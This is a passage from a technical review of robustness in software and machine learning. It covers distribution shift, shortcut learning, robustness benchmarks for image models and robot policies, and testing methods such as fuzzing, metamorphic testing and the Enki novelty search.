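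Their search has two layers. The upper layer picks a setting of the parameters, and the lower layer runs the simulator 100 times with that setting to find the worst run. The upper layer then uses the result to pick a better setting, and repeats this up to 100 times. The worst robustness value does not always help much with this choice. For example, two CarRun settings were 0.190 and 0.184 away from normal and had worst values of 0.130 and 0.125. So the researchers also compared the path of each worst run with that of the worst run under normal conditions, on the theory that an overtrained controller starts to behave differently before it fails. The similarity was 0.900 for one setting and 0.995 for the other, so the setting with the lower similarity was the more promising place to look.

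They tried the method on six simulated systems and compared it with a standard search that combines everything in one layer, giving each the same number of simulations. The table shows how far from normal each search's closest violation was, after scaling to make different parameters comparable.

| System | One-layer search | Two-layer search | Two-layer search with path comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
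| Pole balanced on a cart | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car driving in a circle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| CarRun | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | could not run | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

The two-layer search did better than the standard one wherever both could run, and comparing paths improved the results further in four of the six systems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that engineers use the violations to retrain the controller or to build a monitor for dangerous conditions.

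The one-layer search found no violation for the lunar lander's controller, although a change of only 0.020 was enough to make it fail. A search that finds no violation therefore proves very little, because a better search might find one. Finding a violation does prove that the controller cannot tolerate every change within that distance, at least in the simulator. The figures also cannot be used to rank the six controllers, because the scaled distance depends on the range the researchers allowed for each parameter.

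### Measuring how much worse the behaviour becomes

Under the definitions so far, software either tolerates a deviation or does not. *A Framework to Measure the Robustness of Programs in the Unpredictable Environment* (Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini, 2023) measures how much worse a program does in a changed environment. Its main example is a program that should keep the water level in three connected tanks at 10 on a scale from 0 to 20. The program controls a pump into the first tank and a pump out of the last one, but water also flows into the last tank at a rate it cannot control.

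A penalty function measures how far the system is from its goal. For a water level l the penalty is |l − 10|/10, so a level of 13 has a penalty of 0.3. Because the inflow is random, each moment has a distribution of possible penalties. To compare two environments, one simulates each many times, sorts the penalties at a given moment from smallest to largest and pairs them off in order. The distance is the average amount by which the second penalty in each pair exceeds the first, counting pairs where it does not as zero. If the penalties are 0, 0.1 and 0.2 in one environment and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 in the other, the differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.3, and the distance is about 0.13. This is a one-sided version of the Wasserstein distance, a standard way to compare probability distributions. The overall score is the largest distance at any moment of interest.

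Castiglioni and colleagues ran the same program with an inflow that varied around a fixed average and with one that drifted up and down at random. The average level in the last tank stayed close to 10 in both cases, so comparing averages would have shown little difference, but the levels were more spread out under the drifting inflow. The distance from the fixed-average case to the drifting case was about 0.15, and the distance in the other direction was only about 0.02, so the program did worse when the inflow drifted.

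The researchers use the same distance to define two kinds of robustness, reliability and adaptability. In both, the program starts in a state that is at most η₁ worse than normal. A reliable program never does more than η₂ worse than normal. An adaptable program may do much worse at first, but after a set time it must be no more than η₂ worse than normal. If a gust of wind hits a drone, a reliable controller keeps it close to its path, while an adaptable one may let it blow off course but then brings it back. To test the tank program for adaptability, the researchers tried 100 starting states and took the worst result. An untried state could be worse, so their estimate can be too optimistic, just as a search that finds no violations can be.

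### What each definition requires beforehand

The definitions differ a good deal in what an engineer must already know.

| Definition | What one needs | What one gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Δ | Finite models of the software and the environment, and a safety property | The exact set of tolerated extra transitions |
| Tolerance of a learned controller | A simulator, a choice of parameters with their normal values and ranges, and a requirement in signal temporal logic | The closest violation found so far |
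| Distance between distributions | A model of the program, equations and probabilities for the environment, and a penalty function | An estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much worse the program does |

Δ gives the strongest result, but it only works for software simple enough to model completely. The search for violations only requires running the controller, so it works even when nobody understands how the controller works. Calculating the distance requires probabilities for what the environment does, which are hardest to get for rare events.

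Defining Δ requires neither probabilities nor a formula for how serious a deviation is. Meira-Góes, Kang and colleagues present this as an advantage in *On tolerance of discrete systems with respect to transition perturbations* (2021), the forerunner of the Therac work. But Δ therefore treats common and rare deviations alike. It also cannot rank every pair of designs. If one machine tolerates a skipped key and the other a repeated key, neither is more robust by this definition, and somebody has to judge which mistake matters more.

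Control engineers have tried to reduce how much one must specify about disturbances. In *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications*, Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2025) design controllers to withstand the largest possible disturbance while still meeting their requirement. Their solutions are exact for certain linear systems and have a probabilistic guarantee for more complicated ones. In *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*, Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026) start with a finished controller and calculate how far a disturbance could push the system from its predicted next state before the guarantee fails. They need equations for the undisturbed system, but not a list of disturbances in advance.

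### What lies outside the definitions

An event can count as a tolerated deviation only if the model can represent it. Δ adds transitions only between states already in E and through actions already in E. Meira-Góes and colleagues leave adding new states to future work. Zhang and colleagues vary only the parameters they chose, and the tank program's starting states differ only in water levels and flow rates.

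How much this matters depends on the kind of surprise. For the hospital program that divides the day's temperature readings by four, a model of the ward might count readings from zero to four and have two actions, "take a reading" and "six o'clock". Six o'clock normally comes after the fourth reading. In one of the missing transitions it comes after the third, and the analysis would show that a feverish patient can then go without an alert, even if nobody had thought of a busy day. Δ is therefore well suited to familiar events in a new order or combination.

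The search over parameters is well suited to conditions in which a familiar quantity reaches a new scale. If Cloudflare's engineers had treated the number of features in the bot detector's file as a parameter with a normal value of 60, a search could have found that the proxy crashed at 201. But they would still have had to choose that parameter from among thousands.

Neither Δ nor a search over chosen parameters can include a kind of event that the model leaves out. For example, if a nurse on the same ward started entering temperatures in Fahrenheit, no transition would correspond to the change until somebody added units to the model.

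However, the limit applies to an event's effects, not its causes. In the factory cell that Shih and colleagues analysed, a buffer has room for one part. In one possible deviation, the buffer's unload operation runs but the part stays where it is. The controller proceeds as if the unloading had worked and lets in another part, and the buffer overflows. A jammed gripper, a sticky part or a dip in the power could all have this effect, and the analysis covers them even if no engineer has thought of them. Similarly, the margins that Ait Si and colleagues calculate hold for any disturbance that moves the system by less than the stated amount. Such analyses can therefore cover an unforeseen cause if the model can express its effect.

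### Comparing designs and watching assumptions

An incomplete model can be good enough to compare designs. The comparison of the Therac-20 and the Therac-25 used the same model of a nurse, so any gap in that model affected both. Castiglioni and colleagues similarly compared three tank programs that differed only in how far they let the water level stray before adjusting the pumps. The program with the tightest limits kept the water closest to the target level, but it adjusted the pumps more often, which might wear them out. Quantifying the difference in performance lets an engineer decide whether it justifies the extra wear.

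Writing deviations down also makes people look for them. Kang recommends a method from safety engineering that applies a set of guide words to each assumption. If a network should deliver messages in 50 milliseconds on average, the word "more" suggests slower delivery and the word "not" suggests no delivery. Human mistakes also have standard patterns, such as skipping a step or repeating it. Kang accepts that no practical system will tolerate every deviation, because each protection adds cost and complexity. A driverless car should cope with a failed sensor, for example, but not necessarily with a driver who is trying to hit it.

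Once the assumptions are explicit, a monitor can check them at run time. Kang proposes one that compares the environment's behavior with the list of anticipated deviations. If it detects a deviation on the list, such as a failed computer, it starts the response designed for that case, perhaps switching on a spare. If it detects a deviation that is not on the list, it takes a more drastic step, such as an orderly shutdown. The monitor can detect only deviations that show up in its measurements. On the hospital ward, it could count the readings and warn a doctor at six o'clock that one was missing, but it would not detect a thermometer that always read two degrees too low.

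## Why do learned models fail outside their training conditions, and by how much?

A monitor like Kang's checks a system against a written list of assumptions, but a learned component has no such list because its assumptions are implicit in its training examples. Suppose a company trains a spam filter on a million emails its staff have labelled. Training adjusts the filter's parameters until the average loss over those emails is small. The company then tests the filter on other emails from the same pool, and the filter labels 98.4% of them correctly.

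Statistical theory gives reason to expect the filter to keep doing about this well, but only if new emails come from the same distribution as the old ones. That means each kind of email has to turn up as often as before and need the same label.

Now suppose that 1% of the pool is in French, and that the filter gets 99% of the English emails right but only 40% of the French ones. The French emails hardly affect the average, so training does little to correct these mistakes, and they barely lower the test score. If the company opens an office in Paris and half of its email is then in French, accuracy falls to 69.5%, even though the filter is the same and has seen French before. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a research agenda from the US National Academies, notes that machine learning has traditionally assumed a single, unchanging distribution, and that its algorithms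 break down when the distribution changes, as it inevitably does in real use.

### Changed inputs and changed answers

In the Paris example, the mix of emails changed but the right label for each email did not. Engineers call this covariate shift. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a change in P(X), the probability of each input, while P(Y|X), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same.

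The relation between inputs and correct answers can also change, which *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) calls posterior drift. If the company starts selling watches, an offer of cheap watches may come from a real supplier, and "spam" would then be the wrong label. The gardening app had the same problem when its weather service switched to Fahrenheit.

More training data can help with covariate shift, because one filter can classify both English and French text correctly. It helps much less when the correct labels change. A filter given only the text of the watch offer must label it the same way before and after the company changes its business, so one of those labels will be wrong.

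### A bound on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on how badly a yes-or-no classifier can do in a new setting. They call the training setting the source, S, and the new one the target, T. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in a chosen family satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½D + 4√((2v·log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m) + λ

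Here ε_T(h) is the share of target examples that h gets wrong, and ε_S(h) is the share of source examples.

D measures the difference between the two settings that this family of classifiers can detect. Any two classifiers in the family disagree at some rate in each setting, and D is twice the largest gap between these two rates for any pair.

The square-root term allows for sampling error, because engineers must estimate D from m unlabelled examples from each setting. It shrinks as m grows and increases with v, the family's VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family is.

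Finally, λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier in the family can achieve. If the right answers have changed a lot, λ is large.

For the spam filter, ε_S(h) is 1.6%. Suppose the pair of filters with the largest gap disagree on 1% of the Leeds email and 36% of the email after the Paris office opens, so ½D is 35%. Suppose also that λ is 3%. If there are enough samples to make the square root negligible, the bound is 1.6% + 35% + 3% = 39.6%. The true error of 30.5% is below this bound.

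The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, which achieves λ. On target examples, h can be wrong only where the joint classifier is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in the source can't exceed the sum of their source errors, and in the target it is at most ½D higher. Adding the joint classifier's target error to this limit on disagreement gives the bound.

These results can't predict the amount of error under unforeseen conditions, because estimating D requires examples from the target and finding λ requires labelled ones. Even with examples, the calculation is impractical. Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues explain in a companion paper, *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, that λ is unknown, D is too hard to compute, and the VC dimension is too large to be useful.

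They therefore tested a rough substitute on Amazon reviews, where the task was to tell favourable reviews of clothing from unfavourable ones. They ignored λ and measured distance by how well a simple classifier could tell two product types apart. Books were at a distance of 0.78 from clothing and kitchen appliances at 0.336, and training on the more distant products led to more errors. But for books the distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss, so the substitute was useful only for comparing sources of training data.

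### Shortcuts

A model can also do well in training for a reason that won't hold later. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) recounts how a skin lesion classifier relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous, so ink was associated with cancer in the training images. If the classifier were used as part of the diagnosis, it would see lesions before anyone had marked them, and the ink would be missing.

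Researchers call this shortcut learning, and the ink is a spurious feature. An ordinary test can't expose it, because the test pictures come from the same clinics and have ink on them too. A classifier that ignored the ink might even score lower, because the ink may reflect things the doctors knew that the picture does not show. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists other features that models have used in this way, including image textures, backgrounds, rare words and the habits of clinicians.

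If engineers can guess the shortcut, they can change the training data so that the shortcut no longer works, for example by adding pictures of harmless lesions with ink around them. The National Academies describe preventing shortcuts in general, or even detecting them, as an open research problem.

### Equal test scores, different models

Any classifier that makes the best use of the inked pictures will have the same defect. D'Amour and colleagues showed that a second kind of failure varies from one model to the next. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently under other conditions.

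To look for this, they trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They did this 50 times, changing only the random numbers that set the starting parameters and the order of the examples. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger model that had first learned from a much bigger collection. They then ran all the models on test pictures damaged at the highest level and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between models in percentage points.

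| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 models scored almost the same on ordinary images. Their scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images, and a model's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on pixelated ones. An engineer who retrains a model with the same code and data may therefore change how well it performs on degraded images without seeing any change in its ordinary test score.

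The variation between models is still small next to the average loss. Pixelation lowered the accuracy of the 50 ResNet-50 models by 56 points on average, and picking the model that did best on pixelated images would have reduced that loss by only a few points. Underspecification explains why equally good models differ under stress, but it doesn't explain most of the drop in accuracy.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in ten copies of a model that looks for eye disease in pictures of the retina. Two copies gave equally trustworthy probabilities for the four types of camera in the training data, but not for a fifth type. The copies' scores varied more with the new camera than in the ordinary test (p = 0.007), even after the researchers allowed for the extra noise from having only 287 test pictures instead of 3,712. Their evidence from a model for skin conditions was weaker, because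 only one of the four skin types they analysed showed more variation between copies than chance would easily explain.

### How to score robustness

The simplest measure is a graded test, in which engineers damage the same pictures a little more at each step and record the accuracy. ImageNet-C, for years the standard test of this kind, has five levels of blur, noise, artificial snow and other damage. An early study, Lohn's *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), tested five networks of the time on a thousand pictures, with ten kinds of damage at ten levels. Accuracy was not very high to begin with and mostly fell gradually, with no sharp limit, so Lohn argued that "brittle" was the wrong word for the networks. The loosest failure rate in aviation standards is one failure per thousand hours. To meet it, a component that processed ten images a second would have needed an accuracy of 99.999997%,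 and the best networks had reached the high 80s.

The label for any one picture is right up to some level of damage and then wrong. Average accuracy still falls gradually because different pictures fail at different levels. A passenger whose car misreads one foggy junction therefore experiences a sudden failure.

Averages also hide weak groups, such as the French emails, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the score for whichever group does worst. A common test is Waterbirds, in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a model can use the background as a shortcut. The hard groups are waterbirds against land and landbirds against water. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026), standard training gave a worst-group accuracy of 57.3%. Kumar then altered the training images slightly and recorded which ones the model labelled differently.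 These were much more often exceptions to the shortcut, which the model had fitted one by one. Giving those images more weight in a new round of training raised worst-group accuracy to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for a method that needs group labels.

Worst-group scores are hard to measure reliably because the worst group is often tiny. In a comparison of ways to remove shortcuts, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) had only two examples of the rarest groups in most of its data sets. Models chosen on such data could get both examples right by luck, and their validation scores were well above their test scores. Without labels, estimating the drop in accuracy is no easier. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods that predict a model's accuracy from unlabelled new data. These methods failed on groups with a strong spurious feature, where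 a warning would be most useful.

Effective robustness addresses another problem, which is that models with higher ordinary accuracy usually do better under a shift too. It is a model's accuracy under the shift minus the accuracy expected from its ordinary score. Suppose 70% on ordinary pictures goes with 50% in snow among standard models, and 80% goes with 62%. A model with 75% on ordinary pictures should then get about 56% in snow. If model A scores 80% on ordinary pictures and 63% in snow, its effective robustness is 63 − 62 = 1 point. If model B scores 75% and 61%, its effective robustness is 61 − 56 = 5 points. A is still the better choice for a snowy road, but B loses less to snow than its ordinary score suggests, so its training may be worth copying. The result depends on which models set the expectation. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues,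 2026) notes that it also depends on how the models learned and which pictures count as ordinary.

All these scores can be computed from artificially damaged pictures, which are easy to produce, but engineers want to know how classifiers will perform with real cameras. Wei and colleagues compared artificial damage with photographs of pictures on screens and on paper, using 44 classifiers. For each classifier, they took the pictures it got right and ranked them by the probability it assigned to the right answer after artificial damage. Under mild conditions, the riskiest 20% of pictures by this ranking contained 67% of the failures on screens and 45% of those on paper. Ranking by the classifier's confidence on the undamaged picture found 58% and 36%, and random selection would find 20%. Artificial damage therefore helps predict real failures, but testing only the riskiest fifth would still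 have missed more than half of the failures on paper.

### Image models in 2025 and 2026

ImageNet-C has lost much of its value as a test of how models handle unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues point out that large models now train on images scraped from the web, many of which are blurred, noisy or badly compressed. A high score may mean that a model can cope with new kinds of damage, or only that it saw the same kinds in training.

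Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that rarely appear on the web. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found much lower scores than on ImageNet-C and much larger differences between models. They also had 19 people classify the pictures in a laboratory. People had beaten models on earlier tests of this kind, but the best models now matched or outperformed the best people. The participants had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and might have done better with more time. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that image models fail as soon as they meet something strange.

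Newer models still have trouble with ordinary image edits, as measured by changes in their embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers a model produces from a picture for other software to use. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of change, such as compression and brightness. The embeddings generally changed too much for the models to count as robust, and software that used them became less accurate.

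*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) changes the scene in a picture rather than the quality of the image. Its program starts with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model adds a detail, and a filter removes captions in poor English. An image generator draws pictures from the remaining captions, and an object detector checks that the dragonfly is still there. The program then keeps the picture that is hardest for a weak classifier and adds another detail. After three rounds, the dragonfly might be on a porcelain teacup in front of a blurred pond, with tiny planets circling it.

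On generated images that a program had selected for difficulty, accuracy fell by about 45% for image classifiers and by about 23% for models that answer questions about pictures. Much of the drop comes from this selection, and some may come from flaws in the generated images. The figures don't measure how often a camera in ordinary use would encounter such scenes. Pictures chosen to make the weak ResNet-50 fail also caused failures in newer and larger models with quite different designs. This suggests that different models share some weaknesses, so adding a second model as a backup may protect less than expected.

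### Robot policies in changed scenes

A robot's mistakes can build on each other, because each movement changes what its camera sees next. Many researchers test robot arms on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. The programs that control the arms, called policies, are often vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies, most of which did very well on the standard tasks, by changing one aspect of the scene at a time. The table gives the success rates of three of them.

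| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀ | UniVLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Arm's starting position | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |

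Moving the camera or the arm did far more harm than changing the lighting or tabletop. Adding objects to the table also did little harm to several policies, but moving the target object harmed them a lot, which suggests that these policies had learned where the target usually was.

OpenVLA-OFT was robust to reworded instructions largely because the instructions had little effect on what it did. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction altogether, it did about as well as before on one group of tasks. They then asked for tomato sauce where the original task had been to fetch alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the policies they tested tended to carry out the original task.

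*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) extends the same tasks to 42 kinds of change, 22 made before the robot starts and 20 made while it is working. In tests of 17 policies, changes during the task reduced success by 26.5 points on average. For one policy, LingBot-VA, whether a change did more harm before or during the run depended on what changed. The policy succeeded in 56.7% of runs when the place where an object should go had moved beforehand, and in 29.2% when it moved during the run. When the camera changed, the policy succeeded in 6.3% of runs if the change came beforehand and in 60.8% if it came during the run.

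The benchmark groups its changes into six categories, and the choice of summary can decide which policy looks more robust.

| Success rate | MolmoAct2 | LingBot-VA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| Changes before the start, average | 71.2% | 68.7% |
| Changes before the start, worst category | 0.0% | 35.7% |
| Changes during the task, average | 76.9% | 81.8% |
| Changes during the task, worst category | 58.6% | 59.3% |

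When conditions change before a run starts, MolmoAct2 does better than LingBot-VA on average, but it fails every run in the category covering how the robot carries out its movements. That category contains only one kind of change, so it has little effect on the average. MolmoAct2 is the better choice if an engineer knows this fault won't occur; otherwise there is reason to prefer LingBot-VA. The worst case also depends on how finely the changes are grouped. LingBot-VA averages 35.7% success in its worst category, but that category includes camera changes under which it succeeded in only 6.3% of runs.

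Simulations leave out much of the real world, but tests on real robots are rarer. *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* (2026) compares policies that steer a robot indoors and outdoors using a camera. In snow, a comparatively simple policy called GNM got closest to its goals, while two others, ViNT and NoMaD, stopped early because they misidentified another place as the goal. The more complex policies, which use the diffusion method also found in image generators, were fragile in unfamiliar conditions.

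### The largest stress an agent can handle

A success rate under one fixed change doesn't reveal how close a robot came to its limit. In August 2026, *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) proposed a measure based on Woods's idea of graceful extensibility. It applies to agents in which a language model plans the steps of a household robot. The researchers put the agent under a stress s, such as altered objects or instructions, which they can turn up from 0 to 1. At each level they compare five quantities with a minimum standard. They want high values for progress and for the share of the task completed, so they divide the result by the standard. They want low values for the extra work after a disturbance, for erratic behaviour and for safety violations, so they divide the standard by the result. A ratio of at least 1 means that the agent meets the standard. The margin is then

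M(s) = (average of the K lowest ratios) − 1

and the stress capacity is the largest s at which M(s) is at least zero. If K is 2 and the ratios are 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.9, the margin is (0.9 + 1.1)/2 − 1 = 0, and the agent just passes. It passes even though it misses one standard, which would be a worry if that standard were safety. The researchers calculate the ratios from an agent's poorer runs and not from its average ones, so a few easy successes can't raise the score.

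Ten agents were tested on 400 simulated household tasks. In the table, "recovery cost" means the extra work an agent needs to resume progress on a task.

| Agent | Success rate | Stress capacity | Recovery cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 0.85 | 11.9 |
| SMART-LLM | 55.7% | 0.40 | 28.2 |
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 0.66 | 57.3 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 0.21 | 19.2 |
| CycleVLA | 22.2% | 0.72 | 35.5 |

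CoPAL and SMART-LLM succeed equally often, but CoPAL can tolerate about twice as much stress before it falls below the standard. Stress capacity can't replace the success rate, because CycleVLA has a high stress capacity but fails most of its tasks.

The researchers also tried to raise an agent's limit by detecting when it was waiting or repeating itself and telling it to act or give up. Task completion under stress rose from 83.3% to 91.7%, but recovery cost went from 36.7 to 99.6. Woods would expect extra capacity to involve some tradeoff. He might still object to the name, because graceful extensibility concerns how a system responds to surprise, and a capacity of 0.85 describes how far an agent gets under stresses, and on a scale, that the researchers chose beforehand. Comparing two agents on the same scale is still useful, as it was for the two radiation machines.

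### Are the gaps closing?

Newer and larger models are more robust to many known shifts. BiT, a larger model trained on more data, did far better than ResNet-50 on every kind of image corruption in D'Amour's experiments, and the best image models have since caught up with people on distortions that were new to both. Robot policies have improved quickly on the LIBERO-Plus changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a policy that succeeds in 98.2% of standard tasks and 87.8% of changed ones, including 96.2% of those with a new starting position for the arm, the change that had reduced π₀ to 6.6%. In *RoboSeed* (2026), another policy, trained only on the standard tasks, succeeded in 96.75% of them and 80.03% of 10,030 changed versions.

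Varied training can deal with a specific weakness once somebody has identified it. After the poor results with moved cameras, *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) trained a policy with five camera positions on a real robot. The policy then worked with cameras in new positions, even a handheld one, but it still failed sometimes, for instance when the object was at the edge of the picture or the arm blocked the view.

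But progress on one kind of shift often doesn't help with another. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) loses less than two points under new lighting, a new background or image noise, but moving the camera reduces its success rate to 9.8%. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* provides a more direct test because it includes results for two similar versions of OpenVLA-OFT, one trained on the changed scenes of LIBERO-Plus and the other only on the original tasks. On the new benchmark's changes made before a task starts, their average success rates were 59.2% and 59.3% respectively, so training on the LIBERO-Plus changes gave no overall advantage.

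The bound of Ben-David and colleagues is consistent with both trends. Adding French email, or pictures from five cameras, to the training data reduces the distance D to some of the settings that a system may meet, but D can remain large for a setting that resembles none of the training data. Because benchmark designers look for such settings, new tests will tend to make models look fragile. Old tests tend to overstate the robustness of models that have already seen similar data.

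Some evidence suggests that variety also helps with conditions that training left out. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) gave two models that answer questions about pictures extra training on some types of shortcut, then tested them on other types. The more types the extra training covered, the better both models did on the unseen ones. But their accuracy fell on pictures without a misleading shortcut, perhaps because shortcuts had been helping them there.

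## Can testing find conditions that nobody specified?

Extra training can often repair a weakness once engineers know about it, so they want to find weaknesses before users do. A tester looking for conditions that nobody specified has to choose inputs that nobody thought of and know what the software should have done with them. Testers call the second difficulty the oracle problem, because a test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct.

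A pocket calculator can serve as the oracle for a program that adds up a shopping bill by supplying the correct total. The oracle for a classifier that names the animal in a photograph is usually a person, because a program that could supply the right labels would make the classifier unnecessary. A person can label a few hundred new pictures in an afternoon, but not ten million.

### Testing without knowing the right answer

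A fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs, either at random or by corrupting valid ones, and reports any that make the program crash or hang. Checking only for crashes and hangs is a weak oracle, but it mostly avoids the oracle problem and works for almost any program.

The Ballista project at Carnegie Mellon University, which introduced the term "robustness testing" in the 1990s, chose inputs more systematically. Its researchers tested operating systems with awkward values for each type of data that a function accepts, such as a read-only file or a file that another program has deleted. Some of the tests crashed the whole system.

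A fuzzer could probably have found the bug behind Cloudflare's November outage. By copying rows in the feature file, it would soon have crashed the new proxy, but it would have missed the old proxy's silent failure. A fuzzer would also pass the many randomly changed versions of bubble sort that finished but sorted incorrectly.

Fault injection damages a running system instead of its input. Engineers stop a server, delay messages or corrupt a file, then check whether customers' requests still succeed. This exercises error-handling code that ordinary tests seldom reach. Engineers have to choose the faults, but each fault represents every cause that has the same effect. For example, a message may be lost because of a cut cable or an overloaded switch. Combinations of faults are harder to cover. The storage systems that Yuan and colleagues studied had already undergone fault injection, and most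 of their failures needed several events, usually in a particular order. Fifty possible faults can form 117,600 sequences of three different faults.

Metamorphic testing makes the oracle problem easier because the tester doesn't need to know the correct outputs. She runs the program on two related inputs and checks a relation that should hold between the outputs. For the hospital program that averages a day's temperatures, removing one of several equal readings should leave the average unchanged. Four readings of 39 °C give 39, but three give 29.25, which exposes the division by four. Checking another sensible relation, that the order of the readings should not matter, would miss this fault because the faulty program satisfies it.

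A program can also satisfy a relation and still be wrong. For the gardening app that warns of frost, a tester might require that a lower temperature never cancels a warning. The app still passes this test after its weather service switches to Fahrenheit, even though it then gives no warning on many freezing nights.

A simulator offers a stronger oracle for machines that move. It places every car and pedestrian, so it can detect a collision without labelled images. A search program can then adjust the scene to bring the simulated car closer to a collision. The search for small violations in learned controllers worked in a similar way.

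### Enki: a search for new behaviour

A search for the worst outcome may find the same failure many times. Langford and Betty Cheng of Michigan State University built a tool called Enki that instead looks for conditions that make a system behave in ways unlike those already found, whether good or bad.

A developer first has to write a function that adds the condition to existing data:

x′ = T(g, x)

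Here x is an ordinary picture and x′ is the altered one. For a raindrop on the lens, the four numbers in g are the drop's horizontal position, vertical position, radius and blur. Enki works as follows.

1. It creates ten raindrops with random values of g.
2. It adds each drop to a sample of the training pictures, runs the network on them and records the network's behaviour. The record includes a score for each class of object, the share of the network's artificial neurons that became active, and which ones they were.
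3. It compares each drop's record with those in an archive of earlier drops and calculates how novel it is.
4. It adds the most novel drops to the archive. When the archive holds more than 50, it discards those that contribute least to the variety.
5. It breeds new drops, preferring parents with novel behaviour. Each child takes the first part of its list g from one parent and the rest from the other. Every number in the list then has a 14% chance of shifting slightly.
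6. It returns to step 2, for 50 generations in all.

The novelty of a record p is its average distance from the k most similar records pᵢ in the archive:

novelty(p) = (1/k) · Σ ‖p − pᵢ‖

Langford set k to 3. If the three nearest records lie at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the novelty is 0.2.

Enki measures the distance between the network's behaviours rather than between the raindrops themselves. A hundred drops near the edge of a picture may look different but all have no effect, so Enki is unlikely to keep them. In one run, the archive began with random drops, and after 30 generations it had shifted towards large ones near the centre, where the network's behaviour varied most.

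Langford tested Enki on two networks: the image classifier from the earlier raindrop example, which labels small pictures from CIFAR-10, and a detector that found 88% of the objects in KITTI street scenes. The conditions were lower brightness, lower contrast, raindrops, and all three together. One baseline chose the conditions at random. Another, DeepTest, looked for altered pictures that activate as many neurons as possible, on the theory that these are more likely to expose mistakes. The table shows how many percentage points lower each network scored on Enki's tests than on the baselines'.

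| Condition | Classifier, against DeepTest | Classifier, against random | Detector, against DeepTest | Detector, against random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | 50.3 | 52.8 | 9.7 | 6.3 |
| Contrast | 44.6 | 48.4 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| Raindrops | 16.9 | 17.9 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| All three | 37.6 | 37.9 | 1.0 | 4.9 |

DeepTest's theory was wrong for some of these conditions. When Langford darkened the pictures or lowered their contrast, the harder ones activated fewer neurons, so a search for high activity led to easy pictures. Random choice also produced mostly easy tests. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) say in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that neither varied inputs nor high neuron activity provides much evidence that a whole system is safe.

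The largest gaps in the table should be read with some caution. Brightness could go down to zero, which makes a picture completely black, and zero contrast makes it plain grey. Nobody could name the object in such a picture, so the original label is no longer a fair oracle. A search for varied behaviour is likely to try settings near zero, and the scores do not separate pictures that a person could still recognise from those that nobody could. Langford does advise leaving a picture out of the training data if a raindrop hides its object completely. The raindrop results are better evidence, although a drop could be 18 pixels across in a picture 32 pixels wide.

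Langford then retrained both networks, altering about half the training pictures in each pass with conditions from Enki's archive. The robustness score for a picture is

ψ = 1 / (largest change in the network's predicted probabilities under any of the conditions)

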